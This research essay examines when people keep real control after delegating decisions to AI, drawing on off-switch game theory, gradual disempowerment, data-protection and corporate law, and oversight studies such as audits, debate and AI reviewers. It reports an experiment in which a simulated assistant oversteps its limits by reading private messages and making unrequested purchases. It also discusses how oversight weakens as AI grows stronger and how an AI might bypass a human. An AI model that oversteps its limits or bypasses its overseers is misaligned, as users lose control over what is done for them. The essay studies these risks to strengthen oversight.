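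In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and kept the others, so the two still share the same goals and the human is still rational. In one of their examples, an AI has some code that will delete files from a person's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code suits the older version or the newer one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

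| | Code for the older version | Code for the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, she learns nothing from being asked. With version 1.0 she refuses, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and with version 2.0 she agrees, because it is worth 2. Since each version is equally likely, this policy is worth 1 on average.

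They do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. She gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. So an AI whose interests match hers exactly will sometimes act without asking her, and she is better off on average when it does.

The AI can always defer to the head of operations without loss if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. In year one, a buyer may have heard that a foundry's owner is about to retire, so the AI can learn something by asking. By year five, everything she knows about foundries comes from the AI. Losing the buyers has weakened her ability to correct the AI and, in this theory, the AI's reason to let her.

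Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information can make the AI defer to her less. In a variant of the file example, the AI always asks when she can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking. She can then infer from its question that the code is the other type, and her better information lets her give a better answer. Both are better off, although she decides less often. If the AI could tell her everything it knew, it could always defer without loss, but letting it tell her only part of what it knows can also make it defer less often.

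These games show which behaviour would serve two players with identical goals. They do not describe how existing AI systems behave, and a developer could train a system to wait for approval even when waiting is worse on average. One good reason to do so is that an AI that wrongly believed its goals matched hers would bypass her just as readily. The model also ignores the demands on her attention and covers only one decision, so it leaves out what she might learn from being asked.

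### Many sensible decisions to defer

The case for deferring to a well-informed, aligned AI is strong. In the earlier worked example, the principal lost half of her control when an AI replaced her human agent, but her payoff nearly doubled. If she had insisted on judging everything herself, she would have been worse off by her own standards. The same is true of a patient who overrules a better diagnosis just to be the one who decides.

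In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many such decisions together could deprive people of their influence over the economy, culture and the state. Their argument does not require any AI to seize power or disobey. They say these systems serve people reasonably well today partly because the systems cannot run without people. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and workers are also the customers companies have to please. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse an order. If AI does the work, this dependence weakens, and votes and boycotts lose much of their force.

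Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to punish people who see this happening and try to stop it. If the castings company has sales of €20 million, its six buyers cost 2% of revenue, and a rival without buyers can charge 2% less. Companies may also stop training people for work that they expect AI to take over, which makes the expectation come true. A government could tax the profits and support those who lose their income, but people would then depend on the state for money, and the state would depend less on them.

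In this account, each AI can follow its instructions faithfully while the whole system drifts away from what people want. Measuring α one agent at a time would not reveal this drift. Politicians might keep the formal right to make laws while AI systems advised them on what to pass, drafted the text and explained existing law. The head of operations in year five is in a similar position.

The argument is theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure the process, such as tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, but they report no measurements. Competition also does not remove oversight that pays for itself. If bad contracts cost the rival more than €400,000 a year, the company with buyers could charge less. The argument is stronger for oversight that protects something no company is paid for, such as a town's jobs or a citizen's ability to challenge an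 official decision.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Large-scale unemployment or a political revolt could interrupt that progress. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that gradual disempowerment is possible but argue that delegation alone does not amount to it, because people may still have effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They consider disempowerment permanent only when no realistic way back remains, so how hard delegation is to reverse matters for a whole society as it does for a company.

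Whether deferring is safe therefore depends on what people keep when they defer. Supporters of handing decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars, which do fairly well on the three questions. The police and insurers can count accidents without relying on the car's software, whereas nobody keeps a comparable count of badly chosen foundries. A passenger can also take a train instead, and a regulator can order cars off the road.

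### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about how far people should cede decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. By her account, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Her sources for these internal views are unnamed.

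Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future. Anthropic responded that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

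Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his argument that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

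Castro suggests that the leaders may differ less in practice than their rhetoric implies. All of them sell products that take over more work, and all say that people should remain in charge. They mostly discuss formal authority and say little about how much a person must know or be able to do for her authority to be real. Amodei's distinction has the same gap. Choosing a foundry is a task, so the company in year five would be acceptable under his distinction, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through such tasks.

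Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people share it because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who did not want people to lose power permanently but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Teslo objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for self-determination. Her objection would stand even if the AI had an α of 1, because it concerns who decides rather than how well the decisions turn out.

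The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harder on the companies. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that most of their leaders know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only better option he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI, and he considers the other alternatives he has seen either worse than a handover or too unstable to last.

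## What the law counts as a human decision

European data protection law restricts decisions about people that machines make alone, so judges and regulators have had to work out when a person who signs a decision has really made it. Company law raises a similar question about directors, who must run a company but depend on others for most of what they know about it.

### The credit score that was already a decision

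Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it much harder for a bank to avoid this rule by having an employee refuse a loan.

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also appealed to formal authority, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made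 the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

The CJEU applied Article 22's three conditions to the score:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.
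3. It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The judges looked at the score, which SCHUFA had produced without human involvement. They held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so that it plays a "determining role", producing the score is itself the decision. Article 22 then prohibits producing it unless doing so is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the judges had looked only at the bank's refusal, an employee's involvement might have taken the case outside Article 22.

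The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision may demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. Such a fact is as hard to establish from refusal rates as from approval rates, because a bank that studied every file might refuse most of the same applicants.

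### Proving who decided

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* explains that the CJEU left national courts to judge, case by case, whether a score had played a determining role. The result can depend on who has to produce the evidence. Gesetze Bayern's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) reports a German court's ruling that a claimant who wants to stop a credit agency from scoring people automatically must prove that another company's decision rested decisively and exclusively on the score. "Exclusively" is a stricter standard than "draws strongly", and the lender has most of the evidence.

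In Austria, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later. The regulator reconstructed the process itself and found no human involvement in the rejection. It applied Article 22 to the credit agency KSV1870, whose score had been decisive, and prohibited the agency from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without consent, datenschutz notizen reports.

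Other rulings concern the right to an explanation. In February 2025 the CJEU held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret cannot refuse to answer and must put its claim to a regulator or court (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). That November, the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA had to explain the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, as PPC Land reported. But Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held that this right applies only if an automated decision has actually been made. This can leave applicants stuck, because they may need the explanation to find out whether the score decided their case.

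In August 2026 the Dutch regulator imposed the largest penalty under Article 22, fining Uber €824,990,000 for suspending drivers suspected of fraud, and suspending or removing drivers with low ratings, without any human intervention. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a complaint the CNIL received in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

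In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber dismissal decisions in which employees had taken part. It was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic, and treated the dismissals as automated.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". Britain's regulator, the ICO, added in 2019 that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Under the same guidance, they should also be confident that nobody will penalise them for doing so (Data Protection Report, 2019). If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

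The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a test of this kind into UK statute when it replaced Article 22 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Whoever applies the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers may specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

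Britain's new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company may now leave most significant decisions to a machine if it informs the people affected, lets them make their case and contest the result, and has a human intervene if they ask. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A British company therefore has less reason than one in the EU to hire someone just to sign off on a machine's decisions, but it still has some, because these safeguards don't apply if it can call that person's review meaningful.

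The ICO published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ICO expects a reviewer to understand the system and have real power to override it, and rubber-stamping does not qualify. The ICO (2026) also reported evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. Its final guidance was still forthcoming in mid-November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

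Article 14 of the EU AI Act approaches the matter from the other end, through the design of the system. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and credit scoring. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the system must reach its user in a form that enables the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
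- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Suppose the castings company uses AI to reject job applicants and a recruiter confirms each rejection.

| Law | If she confirms them all unread | If she judges each case herself |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Her decision falls outside Article 22 |
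| UK GDPR | Allowed with safeguards in most cases | The automated-decision rules do not apply |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system must let her oversee it | The same |

Under the SCHUFA ruling, the AI's score could still itself count as a decision if the company draws strongly on it. The last row is the same in both columns because human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's explanation of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

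Article 14 comes close to the first of the three tests for abdication, whether a person would notice a bad recommendation. It also gives her a way to reject one, but does not ensure that she has an alternative. Making people aware of over-reliance may not do much either, since awareness does not give busy recruiters more time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the law's focus on providers, the companies that develop the systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The paper also examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people "aware". A separate article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

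None of this binds anyone yet. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems in use by then are generally exempt until somebody changes their design significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk but defer guidance on how to meet the requirements.

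### Company directors

The castings contract falls outside all these rules because data protection law protects individuals, not companies like the foundries, and the AI Act does not list purchasing as a high-risk use. The people at the top of the castings company answer to company law instead. This example assumes the company is incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are.

Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a corporation's business under the management or direction of a board, whose members must be natural persons. An AI system therefore cannot be a director. Directors may delegate most of the work, but Delaware courts treat delegating too much as abdication. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder argued that a board had abdicated by agreeing to a contract that entitled the chief executive to a large payment if he concluded in good faith that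 the board was interfering unreasonably. The contract could make it expensive for the board to use its authority, but the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that a business decision is not an abdication merely because it limits the board's freedom later.

Directors also need not check everything. Section 141(e) protects them fully when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers and employees. It protects reliance on an outside adviser too, if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's expertise. This is close to the economic argument for rubber-stamping.

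*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows the limits of this protection. The board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved the company's sale for $55 a share at a meeting of about two hours. The directors relied mainly on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They had not read the merger agreement, Van Gorkom did not know its terms well, and nobody had properly valued the company. The price was far above the market price, and many critics thought the deal was a good one. The Delaware Supreme Court still found the directors grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves. It held that section 141(e) protects "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that a talk by someone who had not studied the subject did not qualify as a report.

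Reliance on an AI system fits the statute awkwardly because software is hard to describe as a "person" with professional competence. Directors who consult a chatbot on their own would therefore have a weak claim to protection under that heading. Their claim would be stronger if an officer presented the AI's analysis as her own report, but *Van Gorkom* suggests that what the officer knew would also matter. The head of operations in year five could tell the board which foundry the AI had chosen and repeat its reasons, much as Van Gorkom could repeat the price.

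AI also makes it easier for a board to look informed. Trans Union's directors had almost no documents before them. An AI agent could have given them a valuation, a summary of the agreement and a list of rival buyers within the hour. The directors would have been better informed if they had read and questioned these documents. But the minutes would look much the same if they had only filed them, and a judge who relied on the paperwork could wrongly conclude that the board was informed.

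Careless directors seldom pay damages today. A year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to adopt charters that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A board that leaves purchasing to AI may face a greater risk from its duty of oversight. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), people had died after eating contaminated Blue Bell ice cream, and a shareholder alleged that the company's board had no system for monitoring food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed because making no effort to set up such a system can amount to bad faith. A board might face a similar claim if its only reports on a safety-critical AI agent came from the agent itself, though directors who had honestly tried to monitor the agent would have a good defence.

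### Should liability follow real authority?

Aghion and Tirole mention the view that responsibility should go with real authority. This seems fair, since people would answer for what they actually controlled, but a principal can then benefit from staying ignorant.

In the earlier example of an always-informed AI, α = 0.6, B = 1 and k = 2. Suppose that faulty castings injure someone outside the company after 4% of the contracts that the head of operations signs unread and 2% of those she judges herself. Each injury leads to a claim of 10, ten times the value of her best contract.

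| When she pays for an injury | Checking effort, E | Contracts that lead to an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 3.6% |
| Only if she judged the contract herself | 0.10 | 3.8% |
| Whenever she signed | 0.30 | 3.4% |

Under the middle rule, becoming informed exposes her to an expected claim of 0.2, so she checks half as much as she would with no liability. Under the last rule, becoming informed lowers her expected claim from 0.4 to 0.2, so she checks more.

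This leaves out the company that supplied the AI. If the supplier had to pay for injuries from the choices its software settled, it might make the software safer. If it cut the injury rate for unread contracts from 4% to 3%, the overall rate under the middle rule would fall to 2.9%, lower than under the last rule. The case for making liability follow real authority therefore depends on whether the supplier can prevent more harm than the person who signs.

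Regulators and courts have mostly held the organisation that uses the AI responsible. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the ICO's October 2026 warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

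Within an organisation, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had earlier found no basis for charging Uber. US accident investigators also blamed the driver's inattention, but they criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent.

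The driver could have braked, but the head of operations in year five has no comparable way to prevent a bad contract, so making her personally liable for every signature would not improve her checks. She might refuse to sign, or ask for more pay to cover the risk. If the company pays the claims instead, the cost falls on the people who can decide whether to hire buyers again.

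## Ways of keeping effective control

The castings company could hire six buyers again for €400,000 a year. It also has cheaper remedies, which affect different parts of the model.

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Plans and evidence that are easy to verify | Lowers the checking cost, k |
| Random audits | Set a minimum for checking effort, E, and correct a wrong belief about congruence, α |
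| Judging first, or hearing opposed advisers | Gives the principal information that doesn't come from the agent alone |
| Limits on what the agent may do | Remove some of the choices that would hurt her |
| Sorting cases | Saves her effort for the decisions where it helps |
| A second AI as reviewer | Adds another informed party, with its own α |

### Making proposals easier to check

When the agent is always informed, the principal gains from a lower k and loses nothing. Having her review a plan instead of every step is one way to lower it. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than permission prompts, so plans seem to hold their attention better. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) drafted plans with their agents, partly to make later oversight easier.

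But a plan describes only what the agent intends to do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a step. The head of operations might approve "compare all sixty bids on total cost" and never learn that the agent had read a price in dollars as euros. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers still treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

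A clearer record of the finished work may not help much either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve people. When the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result, even though a person was supervising. The researchers then designed a display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Studies this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, but a display that saves time and raises misplaced confidence could still leave a principal worse off.

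Evidence that she can verify herself is more promising, because she doesn't have to follow the agent's reasoning. Such evidence lets the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's footnote example rule out the project that would lose her money. In the earlier example, 2% of the contracts were bad, and signing them all unread lost an average of €10,000 per contract. If every bad contract is with a foundry close to bankruptcy, and she can check a foundry's solvency in a public register in a minute, she can reject the 2% and sign the rest, which save €10,000 each. She then gains an average of €9,800 per proposal. The AI still chooses among the solvent foundries, but can no longer choose one that would ruin her.

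This protects her only against dangers she can name beforehand, and only if the evidence comes from a source other than the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part, for example with an automated test. This suits software better than purchasing. A foundry's price, delivery date and certificates may all be correct, but the foundry may still be the wrong choice, because the hard part was weighing them against each other.

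### Random audits

A rule that fixes a minimum amount of checking, whatever the principal currently believes, gives her a chance to discover misplaced trust. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 purchasing decisions are bad, and that each decision has a 5% chance of a full audit, in which a buyer starts again from the original bids. The chance that the audits include at least one bad decision is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

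To raise the chance of including at least one bad decision to 95%, the company would have to audit about 14% of decisions. If only two of the 1,000 were bad, the 5% audit would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

Audits are therefore best at revealing common faults. In the special case with two good projects, the earlier overconfident principal (who put α at 0.95 when it was 0.6) would find about twenty choices in fifty audits that she would have made differently, rather than the two or three she expected. With k = 2, checking 5% of proposals reduces her payoff by 0.0025 per proposal, while her mistaken belief was reducing it by 0.03.

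Audits are much worse at ruling out rare disasters. With the contracts above, signing without reading is worthwhile only if fewer than 1% are bad. If fifty audits find nothing wrong, the true share of bad contracts could still be as high as 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. She would need about 300 clean audits to bring that limit down to 1%.

Audits can also deter people from knowingly doing wrong. If an audit has a 5% chance of exposing a buyer who takes a €1,000 bribe, a penalty above €20,000 removes his financial reason to take it. An AI agent faces no such penalty, so auditing it improves its choices only if somebody uses the results to retrain it, change its instructions or replace it.

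A buyer who redoes a decision from the original bids also stays in practice, and may notice a good foundry that the AI left off its shortlist. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests giving people some tasks that an AI could do, so that they keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise when they are tired. These ideas are plausible, but researchers still need to test them on people who oversee agents for months at a time.

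### Judging first and hearing both sides

People agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own view, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. The company could therefore have a buyer choose a foundry before opening the AI's report. Choosing first takes about as long as doing the work without the AI, so it makes sense only for audits and the largest contracts.

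Decision-makers could also hear from a second adviser who argues the opposite case. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) explained why two advocates may find out more than one neutral investigator. If a single investigator's reward depends on the final decision, evidence for one side cancels out evidence for the other, so he gains little from finding both. Two advocates with opposite goals each have a reason to keep looking. An AI agent that is always informed needs no such incentive, but a rival adviser could still tell the head of operations about the poor inspection score that the first report omitted.

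AI safety researchers have tested a similar arrangement, called debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate and chose again, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for either the right or the wrong answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

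Debate helped these judges, but not much, since guessing would have given 50%. The judges who saw a debate also started lower than those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Other studies have found similar results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it slightly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which a stronger single adviser made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with it more often. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Engels and colleagues that compared several oversight methods. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became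 stronger.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues found that debate beats a single adviser when the debaters have read a text that the judge cannot see. The head of operations is in much the same position as the judge, because the AI has read sixty bids and she hasn't. But the experiments gave judges two answers, one of which was right. With sixty foundries, somebody has to pick the two candidates, and debate does not protect her if the best foundry is not one of them.

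Two AI advisers may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate or come from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between two people's errors.

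To see what this costs, suppose she averages the forecasts of n equally good advisers whose errors have a correlation of r. The average squared error, as a share of one adviser's, is:

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If the errors of three people's forecasts have a correlation of r = 0.2, averaging the forecasts reduces the expected squared error to 47% of that of a single forecast. For three models with r = 0.77, the figure is 85%. Three models that agree on a delivery forecast therefore give little more assurance than one. Two advisers told to argue opposing cases avoid part of this problem, but neither can report a fact that both have missed.

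### Letting the agent decide within limits

The principal can also let the agent decide freely within a range that she sets beforehand. Economists call this range a delegation set, an idea they owe to Bengt Holmström. The head of operations could let the earlier expert, who wanted to order d more castings than the company needed (in units of 10,000), choose any amount up to a cap. Her best cap is 1 − d, which gives an average loss of:

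d² − 4d³/3

| Expert's bias, d | Her loss if he may order any amount | Best cap | Her loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |

At d = 0.3, the expert orders the maximum of 0.7 whenever the company needs more than 0.4. The company needs 0.7 on average in those cases, so the cap equals what the principal would order if she knew only that he had reached it. Below the cap, she accepts his bias in return for his knowledge. She does better with this cap than by deciding alone, which would give her a loss of 0.083.

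She has to know the direction of the agent's bias. If he preferred small orders, a cap would not correct his bias and would stop him from ordering enough when the company needed a lot. The limit must also apply to something that matters to her. A cap on the invoice price would not prevent late deliveries.

Aghion and Tirole treat α as given, but remark in a footnote that a principal might raise it by restricting what her subordinates may do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes such restrictions for AI agents. It recommends capping transaction values for agents that have not yet earned trust, requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and supervising agents more closely where results are hard to verify. An agent could then draft an email to a foundry by itself but would need permission to send a binding order.

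The case for reserving irreversible decisions for people is strong, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The case is less clear for decisions whose results are hard to verify. A principal who can't tell a good result from a bad one may be no better at making the decision herself. Keeping such decisions for people protects her only if those people know something the AI doesn't, or if the decision depends on her values rather than on facts.

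A limit must also decide in advance what the agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action individually. Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

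The people who set rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while the other group approved 40%. Yan's data do not show why the rule-setters were more lenient. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

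Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Everyone in the rules group who was asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and many travellers would welcome such a call. But a "never" rule blocks an action even when the user is later too tired to consider each request carefully, as an "ask" rule requires.

### Deciding which cases people should see

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an argument by Microsoft that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested how well sorting by uncertainty works. About 3,500 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability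 that each statement was true.

The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% really were true. An AI that follows its own estimate is then right about 70% of the time on such statements, so the company should give a case to a person only if the person would do better. When the AI's estimate was 50%, the AI alone would have been right about half the time, while people who saw the estimate were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed its estimate. The best rule was to let the AI decide whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to leave the other cases to people.

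| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, with its estimate | 74.9% |

Once the AI had decided the cases where it was confident, showing people its estimate for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if a company wants people to make every decision, it should show them the estimate. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%, but they gained more from the information than they lost by putting in less effort.

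People mostly went wrong by trusting their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. This is a reason to be cautious about having people judge first, since they may keep their first answer even when the AI's is better.

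In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. On its own, the model would be right 86.4% of the time. The best rule would still leave 13.9% of cases to people, but would improve accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people made all the decisions after seeing the model's estimates, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. These figures are projections based on how people behaved with the older model.

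For tasks like this one, the evidence favours letting a strong AI decide most cases alone. With the castings contracts, though, a confident AI may weigh price against delay differently from the head of operations, and sorting cases by confidence would hide that disagreement from her. She should also see cases where the stakes are high and the AI's priorities may differ from hers, even when it is confident. Whoever chooses the thresholds also has a share of the real authority over every case that falls outside them.

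### A second AI as reviewer

In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed the assistant's actions and passed the doubtful ones to a person. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the task required. People still approved 46% of the unrequested ones. If the model had been able to block actions itself, it would have stopped all seven, but also the three required ones. Anthropic's classifier likewise caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did.

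AI judges are sometimes more accurate than people at judging debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, models that imitated judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues had mixed results. In one of their tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance. A company should therefore test an AI reviewer on the company's own decisions before relying on it.

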